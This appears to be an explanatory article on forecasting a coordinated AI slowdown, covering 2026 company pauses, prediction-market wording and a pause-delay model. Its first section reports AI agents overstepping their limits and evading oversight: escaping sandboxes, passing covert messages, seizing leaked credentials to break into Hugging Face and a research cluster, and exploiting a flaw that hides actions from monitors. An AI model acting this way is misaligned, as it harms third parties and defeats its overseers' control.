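# Forecasting a coordinated AI slowdown and updating on company statements

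## What a coordinated slowdown is, and the events that led to the question

A coordinated AI slowdown is an arrangement in which two or more AI developers, or two or more states, hold back the development of the most capable AI systems under shared conditions. Campaigners have asked for one since at least March 2023. In the summer of 2026, senior staff at AI companies began asking for the means to carry one out, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic then independently paused parts of their work for days or weeks. Forecasters have to decide what would count as a coordinated slowdown, and these pauses are useful test cases because they resemble one but do not qualify.

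### Pause, pacing and coordination

The companies are frontier developers, firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers. Its later stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Most of the 2026 pauses concerned RL.

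A pause halts a stated kind of training, research or release for a period. Pacing keeps capability progress slower than is technically possible, without stopping it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the back of the car. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in the same post, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. On that reading, pacing could be under way while AI progress sped up, and an outsider could detect it only by comparing the actual rate with what it would have been otherwise, which makes pacing much harder to check than a pause.

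Companies use the words loosely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI presented a two-week halt as evidence that it was "pacing model development". The halt was a pause by the definitions used here.

OpenAI also paused on its own. It chose what to stop, set its own conditions for restarting, and judged for itself when it had met them. When several companies do this at about the same time, the result is parallel pauses. By the start of September, Anthropic had stopped some training too, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) discussed its pause alongside OpenAI's. The two companies faced similar incidents and took similar steps, but neither made its restart depend on the other.

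The best example of a shared arrangement is still a proposal. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi also quotes, suggested an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a US law that protects companies from antitrust suits over certain voluntary agreements. The companies would form a consortium, pay for an independent body to verify what they do, and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. If a company restarted early, the others would see that it had broken a rule. A slowdown is coordinated when it depends on common terms like these, not when two laboratories happen to be idle in the same week.

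Geoffrey Irving, another researcher in thezvi's collection, argued that when one laboratory stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. If he is right, a lone pause can lead to a shared one, and a forecaster should treat it as possible evidence of a coming coordinated slowdown without counting it as one.

### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face break-in

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the computer scientist Yoshua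 Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who announced a new frontier developer, xAI, in July 2023. No frontier developer stopped training in response to the letter.

Three years later the pressure came from inside the industry. The chronology in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* begins on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and in late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to slow development if necessary. Between those dates the US government held back some releases. Export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several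 weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models but did not limit training.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, led OpenAI to stop training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in back to May. OpenAI was training an internal research model, comparable in scale to its commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, and running many copies of it as agents, programs that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. Many of these agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they could reach a shared service called Artifactory, which delivered software packages. On 12 May an agent left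 a note there asking others for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used a flaw in the service to send a request to the open internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the security response in July.

By then the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Their activity knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but by 8 July the agents had set up another. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Over the next two days agents used previously unknown flaws to run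 their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its investigators to the agents. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The company called the incident a "warning shot". In forecasting terms, it could be a trigger event, meaning an incident or capability jump alarming enough to change what companies or governments will accept.

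### What the companies stopped

On 20 July OpenAI took an emergency first step and shut down the container service on which training ran, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then imposed broader restrictions because of both the break-in and Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to capability levels. Forlini notes that the policy committed the company to pausing development at that level.

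OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the restrictions on 18 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September which of them the company had lifted. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic had found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

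| Company and date | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the break-in | Frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Workloads that OpenAI cleared one by one under new controls | No single end date; many Astra workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Other research and training; customer products | Two weeks |
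| OpenAI, same announcement | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments; external cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | RL training, evaluation and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests of the research systems | 11 days, to 1 October |
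| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing reported | Open-ended |

The last row comes from Reuters, which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. Shelving a release is not evidence either way about whether training continued.

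In every row, the company made the decision alone, and no outside body had to agree to a restart. The measures were also narrower than the phrase "pausing training" suggests. In its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI wrote that the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Forlini nevertheless describes them as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI said the measures came at great cost and delayed frontier research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

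The dates are somewhat uncertain because they come almost entirely from what the companies chose to publish. OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 26 August and 1 September do not give the first or last day of the two-week pause, or the day the hold on the largest run began. If counted from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, that hold lasted 39 days. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

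### The September pause and its end

OpenAI paused frontier training on 20 September after another model escape. It had built what it calls an offline world for training, a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise browsing without touching real sites. A model escaped through an error in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research systems. According to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, the agents found escapes from virtual machines and a way to pass messages through shared hardware, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. A syndicated story in NDTV, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement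 dates it to 20 September.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, so a forecaster who had to settle a question about the pause in mid-October could easily have got it wrong.

The announcement of 23 October also made explicit that OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports the company's condition that it must be able to prevent unauthorised access to the open internet at any time. It also reports that Anthropic had begun to limit internet access for its newest models two weeks earlier. Again, two companies took similar steps without a common rule. InfoCom also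 cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who had doubted that the safety benefit of cutting data centres off from the internet would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

Training continues, so none of this is a pause. It would count as pacing only if it slowed capability progress, and OpenAI maintains that training does not need the live internet. Outsiders can confirm only part of this. On 22 October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

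### Probability, odds and scoring

A forecaster's estimate is a probability, a number between 0 and 1. The same estimate can take the form of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p), and in the other direction p = odds / (1 + odds).

A probability of 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Odds are convenient because new evidence multiplies them. Evidence that doubles odds of 1 to 19 makes them 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. The same evidence would raise a 50% estimate from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. The second increase is much larger in percentage points, although the evidence is equally strong.

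Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable past cases. For example, if one industry in twenty has kept a voluntary moratorium for three months (an invented figure), the base rate is 5%. The disagreement is over which cases are comparable. A short list of cases with no successes does not show that the chance is zero.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. One question is not enough to judge calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilled. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

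The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For yes-or-no questions, it is usually the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the true chance of a slowdown is 10%. A forecaster who gives 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if it does not happen and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.9025 = 0.0925. A forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.1000, and the accurate forecast of 10% has the lowest, 0.0900. In general the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true chance and f is the forecast, so a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. But the penalties here are tiny,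 and for a rare event one outcome does little to distinguish a good forecast from one that was off by a factor of two, so the forecast has to be judged more by the reasoning behind it.

### The reference question

The worked examples all use one question:

*Before 1 January 2029, will at least three of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI hold back frontier training for at least 90 days under a shared arrangement, whether private, legal or by treaty?*

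"Hold back" covers both a pause and pacing. The final words allow for three routes: an agreement among companies, a domestic law or order, and an international agreement. Another forecaster might reasonably choose different thresholds, such as two companies or 60 days, but the ones used here exclude the episodes of 2026. Only two of the five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, appear in the table above. The hold on OpenAI's largest run lasted 39 days on the most natural count, well short of half the required time, and covered only that run. Most important, the companies had no shared arrangement, so longer separate pauses that summer would still have produced a "no".

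The worked figures start from 1 June 2026, three days before Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, to avoid counting evidence twice. A forecaster setting a starting probability in October would already have the break-in, the pauses and the public statements in mind, and updating on them again would inflate the result. An estimate as of 1 June covers the 31 months to the end of 2028 and may draw on the failure of the 2023 letter and the Mythos disclosure of April. The worked figures are illustrations unless they are attributed to a named forecaster.

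The early date also has a weakness, because anyone who sets a June estimate after the summer knows what happened and can't entirely forget it. The best available protection is to base the starting figure on older cases, chosen because they resemble the question and not because they match what happened later.

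## Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast question can be settled if people who disagreed about the probability beforehand can agree afterwards on what happened. "Will AI companies slow down?" would fail this test, because after the pauses of August and September 2026, two readers with the same facts could give opposite answers. Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the outcome, prevent this by specifying who has to act, what they have to hold back and for how long, whether their acts must be linked, who confirms the facts, and by what date. The choice of criteria can change the probability more than most news does.

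### The choices that fix the event

The number of companies a question requires can greatly change its probability. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, opened a contract on AI pauses in December 2024. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays if any one of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses, whereas the reference question needs three companies out of five. As an illustration, if each company had a 10% chance of pausing in a given period and decided independently, the chance that at least one of four paused would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, while the chance that at least three of five did would be about 0.9%. Real companies don't decide independently, since one incident can alarm all of them. If they always moved together, both questions would have a probability of 10%. A forecaster of coordination mainly needs to know how closely the companies'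 decisions are linked, and can't infer that from the price of a contract that requires only one company to pause.

A question can name the companies it covers or describe a class of companies. The question *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) on Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities without staking money, covers any frontier laboratory. Forecasters on a companion question expected five or six such laboratories at the end of 2025. A class includes newcomers, but people may disagree about which companies belong to it. A list avoids that problem until a company merges, changes its name or falls behind. The reference question uses a list, so its criteria should let a successor company take its predecessor's place.

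The choice of which activity counts is just as important. Kalshi's contract covers the development or training of any model and "any other AI research", so halting a single experiment would fit its wording. A trader called quinz objected to this in January 2026, because companies "routinely pause development" over safety concerns. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* preserves the comment. A question on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, is broader in one respect, because it accepts a delayed product release if the company gives safety as its primary reason. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could satisfy that wording even if training never stopped.

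Other ways of slowing down don't involve a pause at all. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper, works from four options that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70% and 25% in the group's example
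- a rule that a company's AI research may use only models from some months earlier, nine in the example
- a cap on the existential risk each company may run, 1% a month in the example, with outside assessors judging the risk.

A question about "pausing training" would cover only a pause. The reference question uses "hold back", which could also cover minimum shares, a risk cap and pacing, but each of the four needs different evidence. To confirm a pause, someone has to check that no computing power is being used to train or improve models. To confirm minimum shares, they have to check how the company classifies its computing. A risk cap depends on an assessment of the danger, about which assessors may well disagree. Pacing is very hard to observe directly, so the workable criterion is a written limit together with evidence that the company changed its plans to meet it. Without that evidence,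 a limit so loose that no company ever reached it would count as a slowdown.

Many questions don't specify how long a pause must last. Kalshi's terms set no minimum, and a pause of any length counts in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which copies a Metaculus question. The Rio Times' *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall to 74.8%* describes a more precise contract on Polymarket, which pays if the United States goes 14 continuous days without a qualifying strike on Iran. A strike qualifies if it is a US air strike or surface-to-surface missile strike that directly hits Iran. Naval gunfire, intercepted missiles and ground incursions don't count. An AI question needs a similar list of the workloads that would break a pause. OpenAI cleared workloads for restart one by one during August, so without such a list two honest readers could count very different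 numbers of paused days.

The Iran contract also requires only that the quiet period *begin* by the deadline, which is why traders were still pricing its November deadlines on 2 December. The reference question, read literally, requires the 90 days to be complete before 1 January 2029, so a slowdown would have to start by 3 October 2028. Counting from June 2026, that leaves about 28 months for a slowdown to start, rather than 31.

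Most of these questions count only pauses "for safety reasons", which is hard to settle when a company has several motives. For example, a laboratory that halts training to repair a security hole protects both the public and its own trade secrets. The reference question instead requires a shared arrangement, which is usually documented in a contract, statute, order or treaty. It would count three companies that obey the same law, even if they had never spoken to each other, but not three that each stopped after the same frightening incident. The Metaculus question on a joint statement also requires a link between companies, but a promise is enough, so it could have resolved Yes even if three laboratories had signed and changed nothing.

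A question also needs sources to establish the facts. Kalshi's full terms list the four companies' releases and reporting in *The New York Times*. The summary that traders see, reproduced in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, lists only the newspaper. A pause that a company announced but the newspaper didn't report would satisfy the full terms but perhaps not the summary. Longterm Wiki describes the contract as effectively a bet on whether the newspaper will publish a certain kind of article. Kalshi can also review an outcome at its discretion, and it decides the payouts if the sources leave the result unclear.

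Finally, the deadline for evidence should be later than the deadline for the event. Kalshi's terms disregard any revision to the sources after the contract expires, which is risky because news can come late, as it did with OpenAI's October restart. The reference question should allow evidence that emerges in, say, the first six months of 2029, provided it concerns what happened before 2029.

### Prices, outcomes and the August test

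The Kalshi contract traded at low prices shortly before the summer's events. Solflare's June 2026 copy shows it at 13%, and ClearMarket's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research before 2027?* shows it at 10% with 212 days left, which dates that figure to about 3 June.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) has a more demanding condition, a pause on all training runs above a certain size by the end of 2025, and it drew lower forecasts. In one copy of the question, the median of 81 forecasters was 4% and the mean 6.7%, so a few gave much higher figures than the rest. In a copy with 85 forecasters, the community figure was 2.5%, and late in 2025 it was 0.1%. Forecasts would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind, because a constant monthly chance that amounts to 4% over the question's 22 months leaves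 about 0.6% for the last three. The late-2025 figure was lower still, so forecasters had probably also become more doubtful that any laboratory would pause.

The joint-statement question opened in May 2023, two months after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The forecast was 10% in a copy with 58 forecasters and 0.5% on Metaculus near the question's close. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* records the result as No. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether companies would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Metaculus also resolved that question No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

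Polymarket reported the highest price on 10 October 2026, when it posted on X that its traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St. relayed the post in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

The table compares these questions by applying each to the same event, the two-week halt that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, together with the hold on its largest planned run. Questions that had already closed are treated as if they were still open.

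| Question | Forecast or price | Outcome | Would OpenAI's August pause resolve it Yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: any of four companies pauses any model's training, or any AI research, for safety reasons before 2027 | 13% and 10%, June 2026 | No settlement record available | Yes |
| Metaculus: one of three companies announces a pause of all runs above a certain size before 2026 | 4%, 2.5%, then 0.1% | Closed 1 January 2026 | Probably not |
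| Metaculus: three or more laboratories jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | 10%, then 0.5% | No | No |
| jleibowich and will_aldred: a listed company pauses a model over dangerous capabilities before 2025 | Not available | No for all three companies above | Arguable |
| Manifold: a company announces a pause with safety as the primary reason before 2027 | Not available | Not available | Yes |
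| Polymarket: Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | 40%, 10 October 2026 | No settlement record available | No, wrong company |
| Reference question | None | Open | No |

The second row is hard to judge because the answer depends on what "a certain size" means. OpenAI held back its largest planned run but let other training continue, which does not sound like a halt to everything above a certain size. But if the cutoff is just below that largest run, OpenAI did pause everything above it, and the question would resolve Yes. Requiring the company to state the size would have avoided this problem.

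The dispute in the fourth row is over cause. OpenAI acted partly because of something a model did, the Hugging Face break-in, and partly because of something OpenAI had found in a model, Astra's possible "Critical" rating. The wording covers only the second reason.

Under its full terms, the Kalshi contract should have ended in August, because the exchange brings the expiry forward when a qualifying event occurs. Records of whether it did, and of whether Kalshi's staff accepted OpenAI's announcement as sufficient, are not readily available. The Polymarket contract's result and rules are equally hard to find. The rules matter because 40% would mean something very different if traders were betting on a complete halt than if they were betting on any interruption, such as the limits Anthropic began placing on its newest models' internet access at about the time of Polymarket's post.

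None of the Yes answers in the table involves coordination. In July 2026, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, suggested that prediction market prices could be a sign of a slowdown. Whether a market supports that reading depends on the event it covers. Someone who used the Kalshi price as the probability of a coordinated slowdown would have had to move from about 10% to near certainty on 18 August, when one company had stopped part of its work for two weeks.

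### Why a price is not simply a probability

The price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise can be read as the probability of that event. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* profiles a trader who paid about 40 cents each for contracts on Google's Gemini leading a model ranking, which corresponds to a chance of about 40%. If the price were too low, well-informed people could profit by buying until it rose. The price is a reliable estimate only to the extent that traders correct it in this way, and that correction is weak for pause contracts.

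Very little money is at stake in the Kalshi contract. It had attracted $27,258 in its first 14 months, according to the market page that Longterm Wiki copied in February 2026. ClearMarket counted $4 of trading in one day in early June and gave a lower total of about $5,000. The Rio Times calls a market thinly traded if less than $50,000 changes hands in a day. Traders were interested in AI companies, since CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported $6 million of trading on when Anthropic would list its shares. But sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On a day with $4 of trading, one person betting ten dollars could account for the difference between 10% and 13%.

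Traders must also wait for their money. Suppose the true chance of the reference event is 5%, a contract on it will not pay for 31 months, and savings earn 5% a year, so that a dollar in the bank would grow to about $1.13. A buyer of Yes expects to receive 5 cents, which is worth 4.4 cents today. A buyer of No expects 95 cents, worth about 84 cents today, and No costs 84 cents when Yes costs 16. So when Yes costs between roughly 4 and 16 cents, neither buyer expects to do better than a savings account, and nobody has a financial reason to correct the price. The range is narrower if the platform pays interest on stakes or the contract is shorter. Over the 212 days that the Kalshi contract had left in June, the same assumptions give a range of about 5 to 8 cents, so the wait alone wouldn't have raised the price of a 5% chance to the 10 or 13 cents that traders were paying.

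Disputed wording could have affected the price, because traders are betting on whether the exchange will *declare* that the event happened. A price of 10% is consistent with a 10% chance of an unmistakable pause. It is equally consistent with a 4% chance of an unmistakable pause plus a 30% chance of a doubtful one that the exchange would accept one time in five. Some kind of pause is much more likely in the second case, but the price alone can't distinguish the two.

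Traders have reason to worry about how a question's rules will be interpreted. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* describes a market with nearly $3 million in trading on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a related but more limited model called Fable. Polymarket then added a rule that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count, which infuriated people who had bet on other dates. Narrow rules can also lead to disputes. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", in which traders challenge an obvious outcome because the named source has not yet published it in the exact form required.

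Kalshi bars employees of its source organisations from the contract, which excludes everyone at the four AI companies, and it bars anyone else who holds important non-public information. Polymarket tightened its own rules in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026), its users may not act on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, or bet on events they can influence. Such bans are easy to defend, because an executive who could call a pause could otherwise profit from calling one. But they also keep out the people who know most, so a price can stay flat while a company is privately planning to stop. According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents were misusing its systems from May onwards, and people who knew this could not lawfully have traded on it. Outsiders look for traces instead, like the student described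 in the Hindustan Times who searches Google's apps and public code for signs of a coming model. A release may leave such traces weeks ahead, but a decision to halt training probably leaves fewer.

Polymarket's 40% has all these weaknesses, and it also comes from the platform's own advertising. Omni's *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket* carries an encyclopedia entry on the company, which cites a *New York Times* review that found hundreds of false and misleading social media posts by Polymarket. Without the trading volume, nobody can tell how much money was behind the figure, though 24/7 Wall St. argued that investors could not ignore it, because participants had real money at risk. A forecaster could reasonably take Polymarket's post about the 40% as a sign that people expected more pauses at Anthropic, but should give little weight to the number.

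Metaculus avoids some of these problems because its forecasters stake no money, so they lose nothing by waiting. The reliability of its figures depends instead on how many people forecast and how often they update. The pause questions have about 60 to 130 forecasters, which makes their figures better evidence than a market with $4 of daily trading, but the difference between 2.5% and 4% is still too small to mean much.

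### How long a pause lasts and how much it delays

A question that defines the length of a pause exactly may still not measure how much later powerful systems arrive, which is what most people care about. The delay can be shorter than the pause because a laboratory's computing power can keep growing while its research is stopped. When work resumes, the laboratory has more and faster machines than before, so it makes up some of the lost time.

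Gan puts this into a model. The scenario begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed that takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every 6 months, in line with the growth in training computation since the early 2010s. In the model the capability frontier *F* advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

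where *K* is the laboratory's total computing power, *x* is the share it gives to capability research, and φ(F) describes how much the laboratory's own models speed up the work. The exponent ε is one half, so four times the computing power gives twice the research speed. Since computing power quadruples in a year, research effort doubles in a year even if the models give no extra help.

Each milestone requires a fixed amount of this effort, which makes the effect of a pause easy to calculate. Suppose a laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of a much larger stock of computing power. It reaches the final milestone in month *T*, where

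2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

The left-hand side is the effort available between the restart and month *T*, and the right-hand side is the effort that 18 months at full speed would have supplied. Solving gives *T* = 23.2. The same method gives the delay at earlier milestones. These figures are illustrations calculated from Gan's equation.

| Milestone's date at full speed | Date after a 12-month pause at the start | Delay |
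|---|---|---|
| Month 0, just after the start | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| Month 18, the final milestone | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |

A year's pause therefore delays the end of the process by about five months. A pause that starts later causes a longer delay because more computing power sits idle. A 12-month pause that began in month 10 would delay the final milestone by about 8.5 months. A 90-day pause at the start, the length in the reference question, would delay it by only about 34 days.

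Gan's paper defines the "lead used" as the largest delay at any milestone, not just the delay at the finish, because a rival could overtake the laboratory at any point. By that measure, the year's pause uses 12 months of lead, even though the laboratory later recovers more than half of them. This helps explain why companies could resist a pause whose lasting effect is small. Their lead over competitors would shrink by the full 12 months early on, and the public would end up with five months of delay, though the laboratory could also spend the whole year on safety research.

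To keep every later milestone a full year behind, the laboratory would also have to hold back after the restart. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so by Gan's equation the laboratory must cut the share it devotes to capability research from one half to one eighth. This is a pause followed by pacing, in the terms used here. The delay shrinks if an agreement expires on the day training resumes, but an agreement that also limits computing afterwards can preserve it. In a real agreement, the terms for the period after the restart may matter more than the headline length of the pause.

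The numbers depend on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. Gan assumes computing power grows at the same rate whatever the laboratory does. If a pause led investors to withhold money or a company to order fewer chips, the delay would be longer. It would be shorter if staff kept improving their methods during the pause, as OpenAI's researchers could in August 2026, when the company stopped only some kinds of training. The paper bases its scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments and presents its results as implications of those judgments. It also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule.

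Forecasters can also ask about delay directly by attaching a condition to a date, as the Metaculus page on the joint statement did. Its 15 forecasters put the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, in May 2030 if three laboratories committed to constrain their systems, and in April 2028 if they did not. The 25-month gap cannot be read as the delay a commitment would cause, because laboratories might be more willing to sign if progress were already slow, which would explain part of the gap. No one can check the May 2030 forecast, because Metaculus annulled it when no joint statement came.

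## How often voluntary pauses have happened and lasted

By 1 June 2026 no group of AI developers had held back training under shared terms, so a base rate for the reference question has to come from other fields. The reference class, meaning the set of past cases used for comparison, has five members: a 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments, a 2012 pause in bird flu research, a US freeze on funding for certain virus research from 2014 to 2017, a halt to nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and the calls for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that children inherit. Because the class is small and mixed, the reasons each pause held or broke down are more useful than the count.

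### Five cases from outside AI

The 1974 moratorium grew out of concern about one planned experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, warned Berg that this was dangerous, and Berg put the experiment on hold (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). Two years later a much easier method let scientists join DNA from any two organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA, and the concern spread from Berg's experiment to the whole field.

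*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues), published on 26 July 1974, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories wanted the moratorium to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They ended the moratorium after seven months and recommended safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the field, later made following the guidelines a condition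 of its grants.

Nobody enforced the moratorium, so a quiet breach might never have come to light. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed it, although many doubted that it was needed. Later accounts repeat this, but they may not be independent confirmation, since one of them, by Grace, quotes Berg's essay as evidence.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in their research, according to Richards's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. Two teams had created mutant strains of the H5N1 bird flu virus, and on 20 December 2011 the US government had asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold details that could let others repeat the work, as Scientific American reported in *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The organisers always meant to resume. Flu researchers Fouchier, García-Sastre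 and Kawaoka said the purpose was to gain time to explain the benefits of the research.

Michael Osterholm, who sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. He was right, as the H5N1 researchers didn't end the pause until 23 January 2013, after 369 days. Even then, they claimed to have met its aims only "in some countries", as quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. Those funded by the US government still couldn't restart because officials had not finished their rules, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

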